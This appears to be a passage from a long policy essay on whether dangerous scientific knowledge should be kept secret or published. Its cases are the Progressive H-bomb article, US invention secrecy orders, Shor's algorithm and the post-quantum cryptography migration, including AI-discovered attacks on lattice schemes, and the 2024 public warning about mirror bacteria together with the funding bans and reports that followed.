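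The government dropped its case on 17 September, four days after an appeals court heard arguments. The court lifted the injunction without deciding whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret as soon as the citizen has them, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. In the settlement a year later, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The defendants had spent about $250,000 on legal fees.

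### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government said that some of Morland's information had never appeared before. It also argued that the article could be secret even where the facts were public, because facts that were harmless when scattered might become dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The defence answered that any diligent person could find the same facts and that other countries already had them or could get them.

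James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times executive, objected more generally in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that all invention combines facts that are already public, so the government's theory would make every new idea about atomic weapons government property. Even so, he suggested not pressing the case to a final decision, because he feared the courts would set a bad precedent.

The government was right that a compilation can add information. Readers can learn from it which facts matter and, from what it leaves out, which ones they can ignore. The few earlier court decisions on the subject also suggest that the public can know each part of something without knowing the whole. But Warren didn't have to rely on this argument, because he found that the article included important concepts that had not been public. The argument is harder to use as a rule for writers, because Morland could check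 whether each of his sources was secret but had to ask the government whether combining them made them secret.

The government also weakened its own secrecy by seeking the injunction. Warren found that public sources already suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type in American weapons, so part of the secret was which guess was right. To win the injunction, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, swore in a public statement that Morland's article described the basic principles "correctly, in general". A government consultant swore that it went "far beyond any other publication" in identifying the actual design. The department's usual policy was never to comment on such articles, because a comment could reveal whether they were accurate. After the lawsuit, any foreign government could learn from the court papers whether Morland was right, which four physicists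 had been unable to tell beforehand.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers a much wider range of technology than the atomic energy laws. Unlike a born-secret law, it takes effect only when somebody applies for a patent. The Patent Office then picks out applications that may interest the military or other defence agencies. If an agency says that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

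The office uses a list of sensitive fields to choose which applications to send on. The House committee found in 1980 that the list had been classified since 1971, so inventors could not look up whether their work was on it. Like the Manhattan Project's guide, the list would itself have revealed sensitive information.

The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in 1951 to 6,149 in 1958, fell to about 3,500 by 1980, and rose again to around 6,000 by the early 2020s. Most orders didn't restrict outsiders. Of the 1,117 orders that the Energy Department renewed in the year before the committee's report, 924 covered the government's own inventions and only 76 covered privately owned ones. But outsiders who did receive orders had little protection. The committee knew of no court that had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with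 the Defense Department since 1945.

Secrecy orders could also outlast their purpose. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of secret scrap had become awkward, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until 1975. The system also gives inventors a reason to publish their ideas instead of applying for a patent, since applying risks a secrecy order.

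### What secrecy delayed and what it cost

Withholding papers in 1940 probably did the most good. The papers were few and specific, the war was already under way, and at least one of them would have corrected an enemy's mistake. The case for secrecy is weaker for the decades after 1945. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen data, although the Manhattan Project had vetted some 400,000 people. Warren pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he inferred that the secret was hard to discover. He may have been right, but we can't tell from this how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from the difficulty of obtaining the material and building the industry. Livermore's experiment with three young physicists suggests that the secrecy of the design was not the main obstacle to building at least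 the simpler atomic bomb.

The harms are easier to document. The Commission restricted large parts of ordinary physics and biology until August 1948, and work on uranium and reactors for longer. Relyea summarises complaints that scientists repeated each other's failures because they couldn't compare notes, and that secrecy put off promising students. In 1957 a patent lawyer told Congress that outsiders did not dare publish an original thought about atomic energy because they could not know what was still secret. Meanwhile, European companies were doing much of the research that made a new method of enriching uranium attractive, and American companies asked to be let in.

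Secrecy also kept the public out of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and James Conant, recommended against it, partly on moral grounds. The government kept their report secret until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues think an open debate might have delayed the bomb and led to an international ban. That is speculation, since Soviet scientists were also working on a hydrogen bomb, but the public certainly lost the chance to hear the advisers' argument before the decision was made. Warren saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he may have been right about Morland's article. But officials also withheld the 1949 report, which contained the kind of judgement citizens do need.

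The *Progressive* case damaged the system's credibility as well. The government kept treating two letters as secret after newspapers had printed them in full, yet it released its own experts' confirmation of the article. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey told Energy Department officials that the Atomic Energy Act hadn't suppressed the information, and asked whether the real weapon was the threat of using the law. A department lawyer said this "may very well be true". In June the department nevertheless told Congress that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism". A threat that courts have never tested can deter people for a long time if, like *Scientific American* and Rotow, they don't want to be the test case.

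### Why it worked as well as it did

Nuclear secrecy had unusual advantages. In 1939 only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, though the plan for secrecy failed because one of them refused. In 1940 Breit could reach nearly every relevant American author through a few journal editors. In the 1950s almost everyone in the United States who might have a dangerous nuclear idea worked for the government or under an agreement with it, so their employer could enforce secrecy. The Commission's legal trouble started when private companies began to have such ideas on their own.

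Governments could also control the scarce material a bomb needs, which comes from large plants that are hard to hide. A plan the State Department published in 1946 would have relied on physical control of materials instead of secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it, but the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty took a similar approach, with inspectors to check that nobody was diverting material from power stations to weapons. These controls made leaks less dangerous. A government that read Morland's article in 1979 still had to obtain the material, build an atomic bomb, and pay for a huge industrial effort before it could have a hydrogen bomb.

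Secrecy is harder to keep in a field with cheap materials and thousands of independent laboratories than in nuclear research, and a leak does more harm because the weapon is easier to build once the idea is known. The Federation of American Scientists raised this possibility in its 1979 brief to Warren, which suggested that recombinant DNA, the technique scientists had discussed at Asilomar four years earlier, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions the public badly needed to discuss. The Federation thought a courtroom was a poor place to resolve such a conflict and urged the two sides to settle privately.

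## What did openly forecasting quantum codebreaking achieve?

Cryptographers have discussed quantum codebreaking openly, in contrast to the secrecy around nuclear research. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how a quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most private communication. He published the method in full, at a time when nobody could build such a machine. By late 2026 no quantum computer was large enough to use the method, and defenders had already replaced much of the encryption it threatens.

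### What Shor found

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. In its best-known form, RSA, a user multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. The system is safe only while nobody can recover the primes from that result, a task that becomes impractically slow on ordinary computers as the numbers grow.

Shor's method turns the search for factors into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 2, 4, 8 and 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2², or 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length efficiently. *Measurement-Based Quantum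 Computation* (2021) illustrates the difference with an ordinary and a quantum computer that each need one second to factor a 30-digit number. For a 100-digit number, the ordinary one needs about three years and the quantum one about 40 seconds.

Shor's paper contained everything an attacker needed except a quantum computer, which many physicists thought was impossible to build. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls the main objection that a calculation with a billion steps seemed to need each step to be accurate to one part in a billion, because there was no apparent way to correct errors during the calculation. According to *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), two physicists called the idea "the experimenter's nightmare".

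Shor, who had given the warning, then made the danger more realistic by showing that quantum computers could correct their own errors, which helped to remove the objection. Within two and a half years of his factoring algorithm, theorists had proved that a machine with reliable enough parts could run a computation of any length.

The warning also attracted people who wanted to build quantum computers. In the spring of 1994, a group of researchers had just finished a paper concluding that an efficient factoring algorithm would be "a good way of pumping funding into the building of an actual quantum computer". *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* recounts that Shor found one within hours of their sending the paper off. Research then grew quickly, and some of it was classified.

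### Could Bell Labs have kept it quiet?

Secrecy was possible for a few days at most. Shor had started with the discrete logarithm, a problem related to factoring whose solution would also break some public-key systems, and he told nobody because he thought he was unlikely to succeed. When he solved it, he told his boss and a few colleagues, and then gave a talk at a Tuesday seminar. That weekend the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani phoned to say he had heard that Shor could factor numbers. The talk hadn't covered factoring, but Shor had solved that problem since giving it. By early May he had explained the algorithm at Columbia and Cornell, and he was soon sending out copies of an unfinished paper.

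If Bell Labs had stopped the seminar, other people would still have had Shor's starting point. Shor got his main clue from a paper by Dan Simon, which he read as a member of a conference committee that rejected it. In Russia, Alexei Kitaev heard about the factoring result, couldn't get hold of the paper, and worked out a different proof. So withholding the method would not have protected it for long once people knew the result. But Kitaev, like Livermore's three physicists, knew there was an answer to find, so his proof doesn't show that he would have thought of the question.

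Later events are better evidence that rediscovery would have been quick. Andrew Steane found an important family of quantum error-correcting codes at about the same time as Shor and a colleague, and Daniel Gottesman independently developed the theory that explained many such codes. An earlier secret in cryptography had also been rediscovered. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973 and kept it secret, but three academics at MIT reinvented it in 1977.

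Suppose Bell Labs had somehow kept the algorithm secret for ten years. People who wanted to build the machine would have lost a decade of funding, but defenders would also have had ten years' less warning. Secrecy would have helped only if it delayed the machine more than the defence. An intelligence agency that learned the secret could also have started building the machine while everyone else went on trusting RSA.

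### A public contest

The US standards agency, NIST, responded quickly to Shor's discovery, arranging a conference on quantum computation in August 1994. But it didn't ask cryptographers to propose replacements for the vulnerable encryption until December 2016, more than 22 years later.

Meanwhile, researchers had been looking for mathematical problems that even a quantum computer could not solve efficiently. By the mid-2000s they were calling the field post-quantum cryptography and holding workshops on it. Many of their designs used lattices, which are regular grids of points that can have many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems to be extremely hard in several hundred.

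NIST ran its search as an open contest, accepting 69 entries in the first round and inviting everyone to attack them. Researchers found several of them insecure, some late in the process. In 2022, weeks after NIST had moved a scheme called SIKE into a further round, two researchers in Belgium broke it completely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack took an hour on a laptop. The two researchers had used a publicly available theorem from 1997 that for years nobody had connected with SIKE.

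Publishing an attack on SIKE did little harm because hardly anyone depended on the scheme yet. If a government had developed its replacement encryption in secret and adopted SIKE, the same discovery would have been a disaster, and whoever made it might not have told anyone. In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM is for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Both use lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, is a slower signature scheme that doesn't use lattices, and NIST included it in case lattice schemes are broken.

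### Why the deadline comes before the machine

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can decrypt them. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

Most defences are in time if they are ready before the weapon is. That isn't enough here, because new encryption does nothing for messages that an attacker has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until someone has the machine. Defenders are in trouble if

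x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, and faces a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 15 years. Records it sends in year 8, just before the switch is complete, must stay secret until year 18, but anyone who intercepted and stored them could read them from year 15. To protect all its records, the hospital would have to finish switching within 5 years. If the records had to stay secret for 20 years, even switching overnight would not protect those it had already sent.

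The hospital can't choose when a large quantum computer arrives and can't do much about how long patients need privacy, so it can only change y, the defence time. The NSA can therefore sensibly demand haste even though nobody knows when the machine will exist.

Signatures are less urgent. An attacker can't forge one until the machine exists, so x is usually zero, and with the same numbers the hospital would have 7 years to spare. But the failure could be worse. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* explains that an attacker who can forge signatures could use a software-update system to run malicious code on other people's machines. Keys that organisations rarely change are the most exposed.

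### How far the migration has come

The best figures come from Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic. Post-quantum encryption covered 29% of the human-generated traffic it saw at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). Cloudflare announced in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that the share had passed half by the last week of October. Martin (2026) puts it at about 70% of browser traffic in December 2026 in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Connections usually combine ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, with an older method, so an attacker has to break both.

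Most of the people behind that traffic did nothing and probably didn't notice the change, because browser makers and network companies made it for them. Apple and Signal did the same for users of their messaging apps. These figures are weak evidence about other systems, such as an old hospital database or the controls of a power station.

Signatures are far behind. In June 2026 Cloudflare wrote that the move to post-quantum authentication had "only just begun". Surveys of organisations are also discouraging. *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) discusses one in which 38% said they had fully assessed their exposure to quantum computers, and only 4% had fully automated the management of their certificates, the digital documents that identify websites and devices. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another, in which nearly half had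 put nobody in charge of the migration. Companies that sell security products ran both surveys, so they had a reason to find problems.

Deadlines for retiring RSA and similar systems have moved earlier. NIST's 2024 guidance was to phase them out by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with earlier dates for the most important federal systems, as *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* describes. Otto (2026) describes the NSA's own rule for new national security purchases in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

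| Deadline | Who | What they must or plan to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers of new US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant encryption |
| 2029 | Google and Cloudflare | Finish their own migrations |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact US federal systems | Replace the methods for agreeing on keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same federal systems | Replace digital signatures |

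A codebreaking quantum computer may also be getting closer. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026) attributes Cloudflare's 2029 target to advances by the company Oratomic and by Google, which withheld the circuits behind its estimate. If someone builds such a computer around 2030, the 1994 warning will have come only just in time, but too late to protect some of the data that attackers have already collected.

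### AI attacks the replacements

In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes. One entry, HAWK, was based on lattices and had survived two rounds of expert review. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's lattice that made the scheme much easier to attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

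HAWK's designers provided a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, as a challenge. Experts had expected an attacker to need about 2⁶⁴ steps to recover a key, but the new attack needed about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. It took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ steps would have taken about 28,000 years. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break. However, their keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security, and small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal.

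Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers, who had had weeks to check the mathematics, withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Keeping quiet would probably not have protected HAWK, because a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had attacked it by a different mathematical route, as *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls it especially concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools had been available to everyone, as they had been for the attack on SIKE.

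On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already in use, are based on structured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

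The attack is faster than earlier ones only when the problem is enormous. As an invented example, suppose an old attack needs 2 to the power n/2 steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 2 to the power 10 × (log₂ n)². At size 256, the new attack is far slower, needing 2⁶⁴⁰ steps compared with 2¹²⁸ for the old one. At size 4,096, it is far faster, needing 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps compared with 2²⁰⁴⁸. The real standards fix the relevant size at 256 and add security by using more components of that size, which helps keep them out of the range where the real attack has an advantage.

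Anthropic had shared drafts on 16 November with the US government and several outside cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The group found no sign in Anthropic's results of a new attack using ordinary computers. But it expects others to improve the quantum attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes.

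One reason to trust the standards has weakened, though. According to the official security analysis of the scheme that became ML-KEM, quoted in June by the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure, but the new algorithm does. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

The review group still recommends migrating because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advises organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, to choose the highest security level they can, and to make every scheme easy to replace. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even if they are less efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommends that organisations already using the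 new standards do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack.

The two weeks of private review let rumours spread that an AI had broken widely used encryption, including false claims about RSA. In News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticises how long the speculation lasted, and Steven Galbraith of the University of Auckland calls the result "over-hyped". On 2 December US agencies added to the uncertainty by mentioning AI discoveries about cryptography now in use, without describing the weaknesses. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that, on the same day, eight technology companies backed the government's call for a faster migration.

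### An unusually favourable case

Shor's warning clearly led to the defence. NIST had no other reason to replace encryption that ordinary computers couldn't break, and companies probably wouldn't have changed billions of connections without a reason. This case supports public warnings much more strongly than the stories about al-Qaeda or Shiro Ishii count against them. But defenders had advantages here that they would not have against most of the weapons in a catalogue of future weapons.

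The attackers needed a machine that only a few governments and companies could hope to build, and after more than 30 years they still haven't built it. In the earlier model, it hardly matters whether publication alerts attackers if their build time is longer than the defence time. Defenders could also send out most of the fix as software, which a few companies could install for nearly everyone. They could test it safely, because breaking a scheme that nobody uses does no harm. By contrast, testing a vaccine against an imagined pathogen may require creating the pathogen first.

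Some of these advantages are incomplete, even in cryptography. In its December guidance, the NSA tells operators to deal separately with equipment they can't update. Attackers also don't always need a rare machine, since the HAWK attack ran on one ordinary server. If an AI model found a comparable weakness in ML-KEM, anyone with the method could use it at once, and systems would depend on whatever older encryption they had combined with ML-KEM. Cryptography Engineering offers the consolation that AI has become good at codebreaking while the world is still choosing new codes and designers can still change them.

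Defenders also started very late, even though conditions favoured them. In the earlier model, defenders begin work on the day of the warning, but NIST took more than 22 years to ask for replacements. A much shorter delay can make publication the worse choice. In the earlier example with a 5% rediscovery rate, a five-year delay raises the chance of an undefended attack after publication from 45% to 58%, compared with 53% if the analyst stays silent.

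## Why did scientists publish the warning about mirror bacteria, and what followed?

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria and asked the world not to create them. Cryptographers could solve the problem Shor had warned about, but these scientists thought nobody could adequately defend against mirror bacteria.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, warned that mirror bacteria, if anyone made them, could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Mirror bacteria would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, and existing bacteria could not evolve into them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular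 shape, so they might miss mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror-image antibiotics might save some patients, but treating whole ecosystems would be impossible.

### From research proposal to warning

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, recounts that no immunologist was in the room. The Foundation made a first grant in 2019, and public funders in China and Germany also paid for large projects in mirror biology.

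A separate inquiry began with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it started to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried the more he read. In February 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner near Washington, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and neither could the leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he then consulted. He recalled that "something about it was new to every person".

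In late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group of scientists tried to disprove the danger of mirror bacteria. Some had wanted to build the organisms. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the 2019 grant, and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute had been at the Virginia meeting. Glass told Ornes that he started "feeling ill" when he realised where his last 20 years of work might lead. Most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first, according to their article.

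In the second half of 2024 the group wrote the article and an accompanying 299-page technical report. Before publishing, they briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. The private phase lasted nearly three years, beginning with Esvelt's dinner with Relman.

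The danger had never been secret. In 1992, when chemists made the first mirror-image protein, others at Purdue University briefly pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by ordinary life. The economist Robin Hanson raised the danger again in 2010. Yet in 2019 the people who knew the field best proposed to build the organisms without seriously examining the risk. This is some of the best evidence against the argument that a published danger must be obvious to anyone in the field, and it means the group could not fairly assume that attackers already knew of the risk.

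### The case for publishing

The technical report begins with a short defence of its own release. The group conceded that publishing it "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development", and that this is not always the best way to deal with a threat. They published anyway because they thought well-meaning scientists would otherwise create mirror bacteria in the normal course of research. They also thought mirror bacteria were still so difficult to create that attackers would gain little for now, and that scientists and governments should agree on restrictions before that changed.

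The history since 2019 strongly supports the claim about well-meaning scientists, and much of the case for publishing depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a warning there is a 40% chance that scientists create mirror bacteria within 30 years, and a one-in-four chance that this leads to disaster through accident or misuse. The risk is then 10%. If a public warning cuts the 40% to 5%, the risk falls to 1.25%. Publishing is then the better choice unless the help it gives attackers adds almost 9 percentage points of risk. For a weapon that no well-meaning scientist wants to build, a warning would bring no such reduction, so any help it gave attackers would be a net loss.

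It may be fairer to compare publishing with private persuasion than with silence. Adamala and Glass, who were among the people best placed to do the work, changed their minds before anything appeared in print. If private conversations alone would have cut the 40% to 15%, the risk would have fallen to 3.75% without publication, and publishing would have removed only another 2.5 percentage points. But private persuasion probably couldn't have lasted. Restrictions have to hold for decades, so they must reach people who are still at school and laboratories where the group knew nobody. Funders can't easily enforce a rule they can't explain to applicants. After briefings on several continents, the worry was also unlikely to stay private for long.

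The claim about difficulty also looks sound, at least for the 2020s. The group estimated that success within a decade would take a project like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. Nobody has built even an ordinary living cell from scratch. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, quoted in *The story of mirror life* (Marshall, 2025), points out that even states with every resource have struggled to make biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

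However, the group claimed only that attackers would gain little in the near term. Someone who read the warning in 2024 can wait for other people to make the work easier. *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could let a wider range of people try. In the earlier model, a long build time protects people because the defence is ready first. Since the group saw no adequate defence, the extra years are useful mainly for agreeing on restrictions.

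The group argued that attackers depend on other people's science. If well-meaning researchers leave a few critical steps undone, creating mirror bacteria will remain too hard for nearly everyone else, which the technical report describes as achievable "with a sustained effort". This is the boldest part of the rationale, because every country with capable laboratories would have to observe much the same limits for as long as biology keeps advancing. Progress in neighbouring fields, which nobody proposes to stop, will also make the work somewhat easier.

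The technical report also had to discuss the feasibility of mirror bacteria at length, because scientists would not have believed an unsupported claim. The report judged that this discussion gave attackers very little they could act on soon. Readers who can't follow the biology have to trust that judgment.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told Marshall that the early warning was "a textbook case of responsible science", because it came before careers and a lot of money depended on the technology. Markus Schmidt, who runs a research and communication company in Vienna, thought biology had far more pressing problems. Both views are reasonable, because estimates of when mirror bacteria might become possible range from 10 to 50 years. But an early agreement does little harm if it covers only things that hardly anyone needs.

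Mirror bacteria are unusual in that few people would have a reason to make them. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity, because chemists could probably make the useful mirror molecules without the bacteria. The bird-flu researchers of 2011 also meant well, but they had already done their experiments and expected real benefits from them. Most attackers would have little use for mirror bacteria either, since the bacteria would kill their own side.

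At the other extreme would be a cheap method of mass killing that one trained person could use within a month and that no honest scientist has any reason to try. A public warning would give attackers something they could use immediately, and there would be no research programme to cancel. The rationale for the mirror-bacteria report would not justify publishing such a warning.

### How institutions responded

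The warning's most direct effect was on the research. In 2025, two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all work to create mirror bacteria had stopped. They had an interest in saying so, but scientists apply for grants and publish their results, so a large open project would be hard to miss.

After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed later that year. Ornes reports that UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium and that large charitable funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, announced they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

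Much of this activity came from the same people as the warning. Some of the authors set up a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, with money from Coefficient Giving, the Sloan Foundation and others. The Fund asked the National Academies to hold their September 2025 workshop on mirror biology. It also staffs the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, an international panel that is drafting recommendations for governments. Two of the panel's four chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, were among the 38 authors. Liu heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which may help the recommendations gain acceptance in China. These meetings show that the authors worked hard to follow up their warning, but they are weaker evidence that it convinced outsiders.

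The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises 26 presentations from a two-day workshop without claiming any consensus. Participants disagreed about how well mirror cells would survive in nature. One noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing, and another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and reconsider.

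International bodies mostly accepted the warning. In a brief published on 9 March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It called for clear red lines and a dedicated global forum before anyone can make such an organism.

The warning also prompted defensive research. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is among those offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work against mirror bacteria, without making the bacteria or anything close to them. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

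### The American funding ban

The firmest government action came on 20 July 2026, with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Most of the policy concerns research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous. It prohibits federal funding for work that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. The first is enhancing the harmful consequences of a biological agent, which, according to a footnote, "includes creation of mirror organisms."

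Seven years earlier, part of the same government had been funding early work towards mirror cells. The ban came 19 months after the warning, whereas NIST took more than 22 years to ask for replacements for the encryption that Shor's algorithm threatened. But refusing to fund a project that hardly anyone still wants is much easier than replacing the world's encryption.

The ban has large gaps. It applies only to federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping all such research by Americans would require new legislation. Universities that receive federal funds must also check their privately funded research and report anything that meets the definition. Companies without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. Purely computational work is generally exempt. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed guidance.

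The footnote also names only the creation of mirror organisms, whereas Adamala and colleagues had asked governments to prevent the production of certain key components as well. Work on components might still go to an independent review body if officials decide it could lead to a prohibited outcome. Even so, the United States seems to have drawn its line close to that outcome. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38 authors, told BBC Science Focus that regulators shouldn't draw the line "just before the final bad outcome", because even a small violation would then put the world at risk.

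### RAND's argument against secrecy

Eleven days after the American policy, RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which rejects secrecy altogether as "infeasible and destabilizing". Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy infeasible because the materials are available worldwide and scientists in many countries have the relevant skills. One of RAND's researchers, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the *Science* article, so this was not an entirely independent opinion.

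Dozens of people in the group kept the worry fairly quiet for nearly three years. They could do so because their only task at that stage was to work out whether the danger was real. Once they wanted laboratories in several countries to stop, they had to tell far more people.

RAND also argues, more convincingly, that openness builds trust and makes miscalculation less likely, whereas a rival that notices secret work on mirror life may assume it is for a weapon. Soviet officials justified their biological weapons programme partly by pointing to a supposed secret American one. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. They consider working with China particularly important.

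The July policy may make that harder because it bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which will very probably include China. American and Chinese scientists can still meet and agree on limits, but joint experiments to settle their disagreements about the risk will be difficult to fund.

Kalra and colleagues also reject waiting for signs of danger before tightening the rules. They expect few reliable early signs, and it might already be too late to contain the first successful experiment. This is a good reason to discuss the danger openly and to let other countries see what laboratories are doing, but neither requires publishing the technical steps.

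On the same day, RAND published advice on how governments should talk about the subject. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, give five principles:

- make the information accessible;
- be transparent;
- use analogies carefully;
- tailor messages to each audience;
- anticipate objections, misperceptions and inaccuracies.

Comparing mirror bacteria to an invasive species makes the ecological concern easy to understand, but comparing them to a bomb would suggest a weapon that its owner can aim. RAND's strategy lists the belief that mirror life could serve as a controllable biological weapon as one reason someone might pursue it. A government that describes the danger badly could encourage that belief.

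Parker and colleagues thought that few people outside specialist circles knew about mirror life, and they wanted governments to lead in explaining it, which would spread the idea further. If they were right about how few people knew, the warning had by then reached many of the scientists and officials it was meant for without becoming common knowledge, which is roughly what someone worried about attention hazards would want. But governments may still need wider support to pass laws, and legislators are unlikely to restrict something they have never heard of.

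### What the critics dispute

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Turner's blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) summarises the commentary Zhu published in *Nature* that September. Zhu argued that a mirror organism is well beyond present-day science, and that stopping research now would be like banning molecular cloning before it had been used to make insulin for diabetics.

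Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, and Zhu doesn't propose to create mirror life. They disagree mainly about mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the structures that make proteins in cells. Adamala would stop short of making them. Zhu thinks they could greatly speed up drug discovery and would still be far from a living organism.

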